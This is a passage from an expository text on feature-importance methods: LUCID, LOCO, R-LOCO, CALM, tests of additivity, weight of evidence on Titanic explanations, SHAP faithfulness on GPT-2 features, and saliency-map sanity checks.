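LUCID = Var[f(Z′, x)] + (f(z, x) − E[f(Z′, x)])²

The first part, the dispersion, is how much the prediction varies over the plausible values. The second, the displacement, is how far the actual prediction lies from the average prediction over those values. Replacing the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are, gives a similar split for class probabilities.

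In the fraud score, half of the payments of any amount come from a new device. For a large payment, the plausible predictions are 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5. The dispersion and the displacement are both 0.3² = 0.09, so the device scores 0.18. For a small payment, both devices lead to a prediction of 0.1, so the device scores 0, whereas its SHAP value was ±0.075. Over all payments, the device averages 0.09. The amount scores 0.245 for new devices and 0.005 for known ones, an average of 0.125. The amount therefore ranks first globally, as before, but far behind the device for a large payment from a known device.

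The score also depends on how common each value is. If only one payment in ten came from a new device, the device would score 0.324 for a large payment when it is new and 0.036 when it is known, although switching it changes the prediction by 0.6 in both cases. The additive model 0.4a + 0.3d would show the same ninefold difference, so a score that changes from case to case does not prove an interaction, as with SHAP.

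#### Leaving a feature out

An older approach, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), retrains the model without the feature and measures how the predictions change. If the reduced model is the best possible one, it predicts the mean E[f(Z′, x)], and the squared change for a case is the displacement. LUCID includes this score without retraining and adds the dispersion. Under squared loss, displacement and dispersion have the same average over all cases, so LUCID's global score is twice LOCO's.

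The two measures can rank features differently for single cases. In one of Wang and colleagues' designs, the prediction is x₁, plus 20 whenever x₂ is among the most extreme 2% of its values. When x₂ is not extreme, leaving it out changes the prediction by only 0.4, which gives a leave-out score of 0.16. Its LUCID score is 8, because each replacement has a 2% chance of changing the prediction by 20. The two measures ranked x₁ and x₂ differently in 67% of cases. The leave-out score is better for explaining why a prediction is higher than usual, while LUCID is closer to showing what could have changed it.

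#### When a zero is misleading

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why a feature may score zero. The model may not use the feature for this case, as with the device in a small payment. All the plausible values of the feature may lead to the same prediction. Or the other features may completely determine this feature's value, so the only possible replacement is the value it already has.

The last of these can hide a feature that the model relies on entirely. Suppose again that every large payment comes from a new device and every small one from a known device. The model 0.1 + 0.7a depends only on the amount, yet the amount scores zero because it can't vary once the device is known. A weaker correlation lowers the score without bringing it to zero. If the prediction is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the average score of x₁ falls from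 2 to 0.38.

LUCID therefore has a version for groups, which replaces several features at once with values drawn jointly. When the amount and the device are replaced together, half the draws give the other kind of payment and change the prediction by 0.7, so the group scores 0.49/2 = 0.245. The models 0.1 + 0.7d and 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.6ad get the same group score, so we can tell from it that the pair matters, but not which of the two features the model uses.

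### Scores checked against exact answers

To estimate LUCID one needs the conditional distribution of each feature, which nobody knows for real data. Wang and colleagues used DR-BART, a Bayesian method that estimates this distribution with many small trees. They compared it with other ways of drawing replacements on five artificial designs, each with 5,000 cases and a formula for the exact score:

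- ARF (adversarial random forest) first estimates the joint distribution of all features.
- cs-PFI draws from subgroups that a tree has found.
- CMR predicts the feature from the others and shuffles the prediction errors.
- CLIQUE's grid and ICI's shuffling ignore the other features.

The table gives the mean squared error of the scores for x₁, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Design | DR-BART | ARF | cs-PFI | CMR | CLIQUE | ICI |
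|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: prediction is x₁ if x₃ > 0, otherwise x₂ | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.56 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Correlation: x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.57 | 4.54 |
| Changing spread: x₁ varies more when x₂ is far from 0 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.56 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Jump: the mean of x₁ depends on whether x₂ and x₃ have the same sign | 0.51 | 1.29 | 78.1 | 1.60 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
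| Extreme tail: prediction jumps by 20 for extreme x₂ | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The features in the switch design are independent, so conditioning doesn't help, and the simplest methods do best. DR-BART has the smallest error in the next three designs and is close to the smallest in the others. The comparison takes LUCID's definition as the truth, so the large errors of CLIQUE and ICI show that they measure something else when features are correlated, not that they measure it badly. The table omits SHAP, its conditional version, LIME and the leave-out score because they also compute other quantities. In the switch design, all four gave x₁ a nonzero score in every case where the model ignores it.

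#### Errors that cancel in the average

The design with the changing spread shows why a method can be right globally but wrong for almost every case. The prediction is x₁, which has mean 0 and variance x₂², and x₂ has variance 1. The exact LUCID score of x₁ is x₁² + x₂². A method that draws replacements for every case from the same pool, which has the overall variance of 1, gives x₁² + 1. Because x₂² averages 1, both formulas average 2, and the global importance is exactly right.

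For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 0.1, the exact score is 0.02, but the pooled method gives 1.01, about fifty times too much. With x₁ = x₂ = 3, the exact score is 18 and the pooled method gives 10. The mean squared error over all cases is E[(x₂² − 1)²] = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, almost exactly the error listed for CLIQUE and ICI in the table. More draws wouldn't reduce this error, and Wang and colleagues prove that no single pool of replacements can bring it below 2. Checking whether the local scores add up to a correct global score would not reveal the problem.

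#### What a good estimate costs

The best way to draw replacement values depends on how the data are distributed, and a user with real data can't look up that distribution. Wang and colleagues ran a further simulation in which the distribution of x₁ changes abruptly between a few regions. With 300 cases and 90 features, the mean squared error was 102 for DR-BART and 6 for cs-PFI. With 3,000 cases, it fell to 4 for DR-BART and 0.3 for cs-PFI.

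DR-BART is also slow. On a credit data set with about 102,000 cases and 10 features, processing one feature took two and a half hours per fold of the data, compared with a minute and a half for plain shuffling. The jobs can run in parallel, and a fitted model of a feature's distribution can be reused for many cases. But DR-BART also gives an uncertainty interval for each score. In the five designs, its 95% intervals contained the exact score of x₁ in 93% to 99% of the cases where x₁ affects the prediction.

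### What matters at which hour

The importance of the hour peaks sharply during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but these peaks largely disappear on days off. This is better evidence of an interaction than most differences in LUCID scores. The other features barely help predict the hour, so the replacement hours are much the same on both kinds of day, and one can compare cases at the same hour, such as 8 a.m. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the difference mainly to the model's changing sensitivity to the hour.

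Averaged over all records, dispersion accounts for 51.3% of the hour's importance score and displacement for 48.7%, close to the equal split that the theory predicts. During the commute on a working day, displacement makes up most of the score, because the model predicts far more rentals than it would at a typical hour. Around midday, the prediction is closer to the average, and a larger share of the score comes from dispersion, or how different the predictions for other hours would be.

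Temperature's score is harder to interpret, because the season and the other features largely predict temperature. The range of plausible temperatures shifts with the season, so the score can change even where the model's response to temperature stays the same. The individual score also understates temperature's role. During the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, the joint score of temperature, humidity and season is well above the sum of their separate scores, and temperature and season account for most of this gap. Overnight, both the joint score and the sum are small.

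### Dividing the data into regions

Instead of scoring every case separately, one can look for groups of cases in which the features matter in the same way. Amoukou and Brunel do this with a method called R-LOCO:

1. Train one model with all the features and one without each feature in turn.
2. For every case, record how much worse the prediction gets without each feature.
3. Group the cases whose lists of losses are similar.
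4. Give each case the average losses of its group as its explanation.

A new case joins the group whose members are closest to it in their feature values. The grouping uses importance, because cases can have similar features and still fall under different rules. In the main test, the prediction is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is negative and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. The average losses for x₁ to x₄ are (⅓, ⅓, 0, 0) when x₆ is negative and (0, 0, ⅓, ⅓) otherwise, so the two groups are easy to separate.

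For each case, Amoukou and Brunel counted how many of the active features appeared at the top of each method's list. The other two tests add curved effects and then products of features.

| Method | Linear | Curved | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the correct groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Grouping by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Global leave-out score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
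| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The second row indicates that most of R-LOCO's mistakes come from the grouping. The SHAP figure for the linear test is hard to reconcile with SHAP's formula. Exact SHAP scores for this test are 0.75 times the value of an active feature and 0.25 times the value of an inactive one. Amoukou and Brunel say they left out x₆. Without it, these scores should rank the active features highest about 80% of the time. SHAP assigns some importance to inactive features, but probably less than the table suggests.

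Grouping can also fail for a simpler reason. If the prediction is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, the squared losses are the same on both sides, so R-LOCO can't separate the two cases. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed changes in the prediction, which differ.

A more radical option is to build the regions into the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces the conditionally additive local model, or CALM. Like an additive model, it sums the values of one curve per feature, but a feature may have several curves to choose from, and simple conditions on other features determine which one applies. Training begins by fitting an ordinary black-box model. To find the conditions, it then splits the data so that the black box's ICE curves for a feature lie close together within each part.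 Finally, it fits one new curve per part to the data.

On the full Bike Sharing data, with a single split per feature, the hour gets one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m. it contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Moving from 8 to 10 a.m. lowers the prediction by 353 on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off. Temperature has one curve for the hours up to 6 a.m., when it barely matters, and another from 7 a.m. on. The curves are the model itself, so these numbers don't depend on a separate explanation that could be wrong. However, moving the hour from 6 to 7 a.m. also switches the temperature curve, so the prediction jumps by more than the hour's curve shows. For classification, the curves add up in log-odds, not in probability.

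Humidity has a single curve in this model, but its LUCID score changed over the day. The two analyses used different models and different sets of records, so their results need not agree. Both results could hold even for a single model, because LUCID scores also change when humidity, or its plausible range, differs between hours. Of the two features whose importance varied over the day, only temperature clearly has an effect that depends on the hour.

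Across 24 data sets, 10 of them for classification, CALM was never clearly less accurate than a standard additive model and was clearly more accurate on 11. It added about eight curves on average. But it was clearly less accurate than XGBoost, a standard black-box method, on 15 of the 24, and clearly less accurate than an additive model with two-feature interaction terms on 11. In a study, 25 people correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's curves and 34% using the heatmaps of a model with interaction terms. All participants saw the two in the same order, so practice may account for part of the difference.

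The regions are fairly stable. When the researchers refitted CALM on five overlapping portions of each data set, either all five versions split the feature or none did for 77% of the features, and the complete set of conditions was the same in all five for 71%. This is reassuring for most features, but it doesn't formally test whether importance varies more than it would by chance.

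## Titanic survival: testing whether one ranking fits every passenger

The claim that feature importance does not vary from passenger to passenger could mean three things, and each needs a different test.

| Hypothesis | Exact statement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect for anyone | The output never changes with the feature, whatever the other features are | Compare predictions with and without the feature |
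| Same effect for everyone (additivity) | f = g(this feature) + h(all other features) | Look for effects that no such sum can reproduce |
| One ranking for everyone | The same features lead the local importance scores in every case | Compare the leading features of single cases |

A feature with no effect for anyone also satisfies additivity, because g is then constant. But a model can be additive without having one ranking. In the model 0.4a + 0.3d, if nine in ten payments are large, the amount's SHAP score is +0.04 for a large payment and −0.36 for a small one. The device's score is ±0.15, so the device ranks first for large payments and the amount ranks first for small ones. A model can also have one ranking when its features interact. In 0.5a + 0.1d + 0.1ad, switching the amount always changes the score by at least 0.5, while switching the device changes it by at most 0.2, so the amount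 ranks first for every payment.

Each hypothesis can also be about the trained model or about the process that produced the data. For a trained model, exact calculations like those for the fraud score are enough to prove an interaction, without a p-value. Statistical tests are needed when the explanations are random, or when the hypothesis is about the process, because a model can pick up interactions by chance.

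### Fifty passengers

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, tested the hypothesis of one ranking on the Titanic data, where a classifier predicts whether a passenger survived. Historical analyses point to sex (because of the "women first" policy) and passenger class as the main influences. The researchers trained a random forest, explained its predictions for 50 passengers with LIME and SHAP, and checked whether sex and class were the top two features. Their test quantity is the weight of evidence:

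woe(h : e) = log [ O(h | e) / O(h) ], where O(h) = p(h) / (1 − p(h))

Here h is the hypothesis that sex and class lead the explanation for this passenger, e is the evidence from repeated runs of the explanation method, and O is the odds. Before any runs, every combination of relevant and irrelevant features counts as equally likely, so two named features are both relevant with probability ¼, or odds of 1 to 3. After the runs, p(h | e) is the share of runs, p, in which the top two features are exactly sex and class. The weight of evidence is then log[3p/(1 − p)], which is 0 for a share of 25%, 1.1 for 50% and 3.3 for 90%. It is infinite at 100% and minus infinity at 0%.

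SHAP's explanations gave infinite support for 23 passengers and infinite contradiction for 27. The values are infinite because SHAP returned the same scores on every run, so sex and class were the top two features in either all of a passenger's runs or none of them. One run per passenger would have given the same split. LIME's explanations gave infinite support for 27 passengers and finite positive support for the other 23, for whom sex and class led in more than a quarter of the runs but not all. LIME's results can vary between runs because it draws new artificial cases each time, and when two features are nearly tied, a new draw can change which of them makes the top two.

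LIME's better agreement with the hypothesis is weak evidence that sex and class mattered for everyone. For the fraud score, LIME's slopes showed only about a fifth of the real variation, so on the Titanic data it may be returning something close to a global ranking. In a separate experiment on artificial data, Conti and colleagues found that LIME's measured agreement with the model depended on the width of the neighbourhood. LIME and SHAP also contradict each other on some passengers, although both were explaining the same forest. LIME put sex and class on top in every run for 27 of the 50 passengers, and SHAP did so in no run for 27, so at least four passengers must be in both groups.

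The zero point of the scale is somewhat arbitrary too. A method that picked two of the seven features at random would pick sex and class once in 21 runs on average, which gives a weight of about −1.9. The weight isn't zero because the prior allows any number of relevant features, while the procedure always picks two.

#### What the split reveals about the forest

No single pair of leading features fits SHAP's explanations of all 50 passengers, as the 27 counterexamples show. These counterexamples don't establish that the forest has interactions. In an additive model, too, class could rank first for first-class passengers and age for second-class ones, because second class is closer to the average. Conti and colleagues found that supporting and contradicting passengers lay in different parts of the feature space, and suggest that features such as age become the most important in some regions.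 An additive model could also produce that pattern.

The exact match is also strict. If age narrowly outranks class, the result is minus infinity, just as it would be if neither sex nor class ranked near the top. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this and propose partial matches.

Infinite support doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, either. Conti and colleagues prove that when the hypothesis comes from a method's own average scores, the weight of evidence goes to infinity as the scores stop varying between runs, so a method that returned the same wrong ranking every time would also get infinite support. With such hypotheses, the weight of evidence for SHAP was infinite for all 50 cases in data on diabetes and on customer churn, while for LIME it was infinite for 5 in each.

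### Tests of additivity

To find out whether a model uses class differently for men and women, one has to test additivity itself. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu measure how much of the joint effect of two features remains after subtracting their separate effects:

H² = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

F_j is the average prediction at each value of feature j, and F_jk is the average at each pair of values of features j and k, both shifted to have a mean of zero. The sums run over all cases. For the fraud score, F_jk is the score minus 0.30, the amount's separate effect is ±0.20 and the device's is ±0.15. Subtracting both effects from F_jk leaves +0.15 or −0.15 for each of the four payments, so H² = 0.09/0.34 = 0.26. The equal-weight LIME line left the same 26% of the variance unexplained.

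For a trained model, any H above zero indicates an interaction. For the process behind the data, zero is the wrong yardstick, because even a model trained on perfectly additive data will pick up some interactions by chance. Friedman and Popescu therefore build a reference distribution:

1. Fit a model without interactions to the data.
2. Generate new outcomes from that model, leaving the features as they are. For a classifier, this means drawing each label at random with the probability that the additive model predicts.
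3. Train the full model on the new outcomes with the original settings.
4. Compute H, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

If the original H exceeds 95% of these values, the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. It may still be tiny, because H² is a fraction of the pair's joint effect. One can divide by the variance of the whole model instead to pick out only the influential interactions.

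#### Finding the real plot

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, follow similar steps but have a person judge plots of conditional expectation curves. These curves are parallel if the model is additive in the feature. They make 19 plots from models trained on artificial additive data, insert the real plot at a random position, and ask a viewer to find the one that looks different. A guess has a one in 20 chance of being right, so a correct pick counts as significant at the 5% level. The viewer doesn't need to know in advance what the difference might look like.

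They tried this on data from a trial in which 156 depressed patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve was flat, as if the choice of treatment made no difference, but the individual curves crossed. For individual patients, the model predicted differences of up to three points on a depression scale in either direction. It generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones. The real plot stood out among the 20.

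The result was weaker for a neural network that rated white wines. Its curves for acidity (pH) were also far from parallel, but one of the 19 artificial plots looked much the same, so the network could evidently produce such curves from data without the interaction. Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence modest. The curves still show how this network's predictions change with pH, which is enough for someone who cares only about those predictions.

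#### Shuffled outcomes

Shuffling the outcomes gives a simpler reference distribution. PINT, a procedure from *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), measures how widely a feature's centred curves spread around their average. It then retrains the model many times on shuffled outcomes and flags the feature if the original spread exceeds 95% of the spreads after shuffling.

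Shuffling destroys the features' separate effects along with their interactions, so PINT compares the model with the case where no feature predicts the outcome. But in an additive relationship, features can still predict the outcome separately, without interacting. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* therefore calls PINT a detection procedure and not a formal test. PINT does control false positives if the learning algorithm is no more likely to find spurious interactions in the real data than in the shuffled data. This can fail when features are strongly correlated and a spurious effect is easier to learn than the true one.

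#### Grids and samples of cases

Random forests allow a test with a known distribution, which Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, derive. Suppose a forest predicts survival from sex and class alone. Its predictions fill a grid of two sexes by three classes, and for each cell one computes

prediction − row mean − column mean + overall mean

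which should be zero everywhere if the features are additive. If each tree trains on a suitable random subsample, the forest's predictions are approximately normal, and a weighted sum of the squared remainders follows a chi-squared distribution, here with 2 degrees of freedom. Subtracting only the row means gives a test of whether the column feature has any effect at all. With more features, another version tests whether sex and class interact with each other while leaving both free to interact with age. The usual random forest draws bootstrap samples instead of subsamples, so one has to train the forest with the test in mind.

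*Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) describes another permutation test of whether a feature has any effect, one that needs far fewer trees. The test randomly swaps trees between two forests and checks how the difference in their errors changes.

In *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, Lee, Sood and Craven (2018) test whether pairs of features interact in a trained model. For each case in a sample, they change one feature, then the other, then both, and compare the effect of changing both with the sum of the separate effects. A Wilcoxon test, which uses the signs and ranks of the differences, checks whether the median difference is zero. On artificial models with 500 features, the method detected 37% of the true interactions with 64 test cases and 84% with 1,024, while false discoveries stayed below 5%.

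Whether the test detects an interaction can depend on how the features are changed. If we flip both features of the fraud score, the difference is −0.6 for half the payments and +0.6 for the other half, so the test would miss a very large interaction. If we set the features to zero, as Lee and colleagues did in this experiment, the difference is −0.6 for large payments from new devices and 0 for the rest. The Wilcoxon test normally ignores zeros, so it can detect this interaction.

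### Why the spread of SHAP scores is not a test

It would be quicker to compute SHAP scores for many cases and conclude that a feature's importance varies if its scores differ widely. But the scores also differ in additive models, where only the feature's own value matters. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* gives a general formula that separates the two sources of spread:

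φ_j = main effect of x_j + ½ × interactions with one other feature + ⅓ × interactions with two others + …

A feature's main effect alone can make its SHAP scores vary widely. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses an additive model in which x₁ is squared, so the SHAP scores of x₁ can differ greatly from case to case. For the fraud score, the main effect accounts for 80% of the variance in the device's SHAP scores. The interaction accounts for the other 20% and is the part relevant to whether the device's importance varies from case to case.

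The spread can also be too small, because the fractions in the formula mean that an interaction among four features adds only a quarter of its size to each score. A better measure is the scatter of exact scores among cases that share the feature's value, since only interactions can cause that scatter. Answering a question about the data still requires comparing the scatter with a reference distribution.

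### Is the feature important for anyone?

The hypothesis that a feature has no effect for anyone sounds like the easiest to test. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, explain why it is hard when importance is local. They want to know which patient characteristics help predict how much a treatment will help. (A characteristic that changes a treatment's effect interacts with the treatment, so this is also a test of one kind of additivity.) One of their measures compares the effect predicted from all characteristics, τ(x), with the effect predicted without characteristic j:

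γ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x without x_j)

Under the null hypothesis, γ(x) is zero for everyone. One could test this using the average of γ² over all passengers. But this average can't be negative, so zero is at the edge of its possible range, where the usual statistical methods are not valid.

A single value of γ is enough to see the problem. Suppose the estimate is γ + Z/√n, where Z is normal noise and n is the number of patients. Its square is

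γ² + 2γZ/√n + Z²/n

If γ isn't zero, the middle term dominates the error in large samples, so the error is approximately normal. That term vanishes when γ is zero, leaving Z²/n, which is never negative and not normal. A standard confidence interval therefore fails when γ is zero, which is the case being tested.

Testing many passengers separately also makes false alarms likely. If the feature mattered to nobody and we ran 50 independent tests at the 5% level, one per passenger, we would still get at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Each test would also have very little data, since few passengers share exactly the same features.

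Morzywołek and colleagues deal with these problems by averaging γ over similar patients and testing the whole smoothed function at once. With suitable averaging, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if γ is. One test per characteristic then covers all patients, and a standard adjustment accounts for testing several characteristics. In simulations with 250 to 2,000 patients, the false positive rate stayed near its intended level, but the test often missed real effects in the smaller samples.

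They applied the test to 597 participants in a Covid vaccine trial. A person's country and antibody level before vaccination mattered for how much the vaccine raised antibodies, according to two of the three importance measures. People who started with lower levels gained more. Such a result shows only that a characteristic matters for someone. To find out for whom, one can use the confidence bands around the smoothed function or run the test on a chosen group.

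These tests examine the process that generated the data. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) instead tests importance given a trained model. It checks whether a feature's SHAP scores help predict the real outcomes when the other features' scores are already known. In a forest that predicts relapse-free survival in colorectal cancer, the genes' scores clearly helped (p = 0.00002), although leaving the genes out reduced a common accuracy measure only from 0.754 to 0.731. The test uses scores for individual patients but measures importance across all of them together, so it can't show whether the genes mattered equally for every patient.

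### Local and global scores for a language model

If importance varies between cases, scores for a single case should predict what happens in that case better than averages do. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive in any given sentence. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise positive film reviews from these features, and computed SHAP scores for both. For each of 100 sentences, they then switched off features one at a time inside the language model and measured how this changed the probability of the word "wonderful" relative to "awful".

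The table gives the average rank correlation between SHAP scores and measured effects, where "global" means a feature's average score over many sentences.

| What the scores should predict | Linear, local | Linear, global | Network, local | Network, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, all candidate features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size of effect, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
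| Direction of effect, all candidate features | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction of effect, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With all candidate features included, local scores predicted the size of the effects better in all 100 sentences. But many features with high average scores are inactive in a given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear classifier, which has no interactions, and reversed for the network. Local scores seem to have done better mainly because they reflect which features are present, rather than differences in how the model uses them.

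Local scores still predicted direction better than global scores, and among active features they did so in about nine sentences out of ten. However, their correlations were only about 0.1, and the gap is wide because the global scores tended to point in the wrong direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the evaluated sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference should be close to zero, and its sign should depend largely on chance.

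The linear classifier's weights are also global, but in a separate test that increased the activity of 116 features one at a time, they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for the average SHAP scores. The advantage of local scores in predicting direction may therefore come more from how SHAP scores average out than from variation in importance between sentences.

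## Image classifiers with scrambled weights: the sanity checks

An attribution method can show how a model's reliance on features varies from case to case only if its scores depend on the model. But some popular methods for image classifiers give almost the same explanation after all the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers.

For images, an attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which gives each pixel a score for one prediction and shows the scores as a picture. If a classifier recognises a bird and the map highlights the bird, people tend to accept the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why this is risky. An edge detector, a classic tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures much like some saliency maps, and it uses no classifier at all. They proposed two checks that an edge detector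 would fail:

- Replace the trained model's weights with random numbers and explain the same images again.
- Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new model on them, and compare its explanations with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

A map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized can't help anyone find faults in the model, and one that doesn't change when the labels are shuffled can't explain how the images relate to the labels. For example, if the explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it doesn't explain the diagnosis.

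### The experiment

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They scrambled the weights from the output layer towards the input, in 17 steps for Inception v3, until nothing the network had learned was left. In a separate run, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact.

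Most of the methods compared start from the gradient, the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. Some multiply it by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients gives similar maps by adding up slopes along a path from a baseline. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it computes the slope backwards through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of regions, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

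To compare the maps before and after scrambling, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, with their signs
- the same rank correlation after dropping the signs
- SSIM, a measure of image similarity that compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch
- HOG similarity, the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps

All four are near zero for unrelated maps. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 images to pure noise, every average was within 0.002 of zero.

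The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights were scrambled, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same on every network and data set. In one example of this failure, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for a copy with completely random weights.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, and SSIM, HOG and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began, because pixels that had counted for the class now often counted against it. Even for the methods that passed, the result depended somewhat on the measure. By SSIM, GradCAM's maps on Inception v3 were among those that changed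 least, along with those of the two guided methods.

In the other check, the networks memorized the shuffled labels, scoring above 95% on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. The gradient maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. The Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit clearly, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

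### Why the maps show edges

A very small network shows where the edges come from. Suppose it slides one filter of 3 × 3 weights over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The slope of the output with respect to a pixel is then the sum of the weights applied to that pixel wherever the filter's result was positive. In a uniform part of the image, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the slope is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, some results are positive and others are not, so the slope changes. A map of the slopes will therefore tend to outline the edges whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

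On digit images, methods that multiply the slopes by the input produce a map in the shape of the digit even if the slopes are random. The background pixels are zero, so their product with any slope is also zero, and only the digit itself can be visible in the map.

### Perhaps the map shouldn't change

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises the most basic objection, which is that a good method could produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks. In an MNIST image, only the digit's pixels carry any information, so a trained network should respond to them, and an untrained one will too. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object, so they may have the same problem.

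Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight:

- Half of the digits lose their lower half, and the network must tell whether an image is complete.
- Each image shows a digit with a rectangle, a circle or no extra shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape.
- Two small photographs stand side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

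Guided backpropagation passed on all three. For the pairs of photographs, its maps highlighted only the relevant picture when the network was trained, but both pictures when it was random. The plain gradient did no better, although the two methods had performed very differently in the original checks.

The evidence is a set of example images without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. It helps less with ordinary photographs. Whatever the reason, someone looking for a fault in an ImageNet classifier still gets a map that would look much the same if the weights were scrambled. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they argue that a failed check counts against a method only if the correct explanation should have changed.

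### Noisy maps get good scores

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the check ranks methods in nearly the opposite order to another common test. For that test, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one by one and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation found the influential regions better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did.

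Part of the reason lies in SSIM. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor almost vanishes. A method that printed random dots would therefore get an excellent score, since its dots would be different after scrambling. (They would also be different without scrambling.) The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives the gradient method an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

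### What scrambling leaves intact

Scrambling from the output downwards also leaves some of the network's original behavior intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no layer above them can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose two groups of units of equal size, one ten times as active as the other, are given random weights. If the more active group adds to the output, the less active group has only about a 3% chance of adding more, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. Scrambling a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation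 should hardly have changed.

These arguments explain why good maps change slowly while part of the network is still intact. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation in the original experiment, because its maps for Inception v3 still looked the same when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues still recommend the check, but only as a yes-or-no test of whether scrambling has any effect on the explanation, not for ranking methods that pass.

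They concede that the blurring test makes images partly unrealistic, and that hiding regions in a different way could give a different order. But unlike the scrambling test, it examines the trained model that people will use.

### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check. Their smooth version reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the maps. This made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

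The efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, calculates how evenly they spread over the bins (the entropy H), and scrambles the whole network at once. The result is

(H after scrambling − H before) / H before

A faithful method should give a more disordered map when the network's weights are random, so its score should be positive. Random dots are equally disordered before and after randomization, so they score about zero, which fixes the worst fault of the original test. In this version, guided backpropagation ranked above both the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

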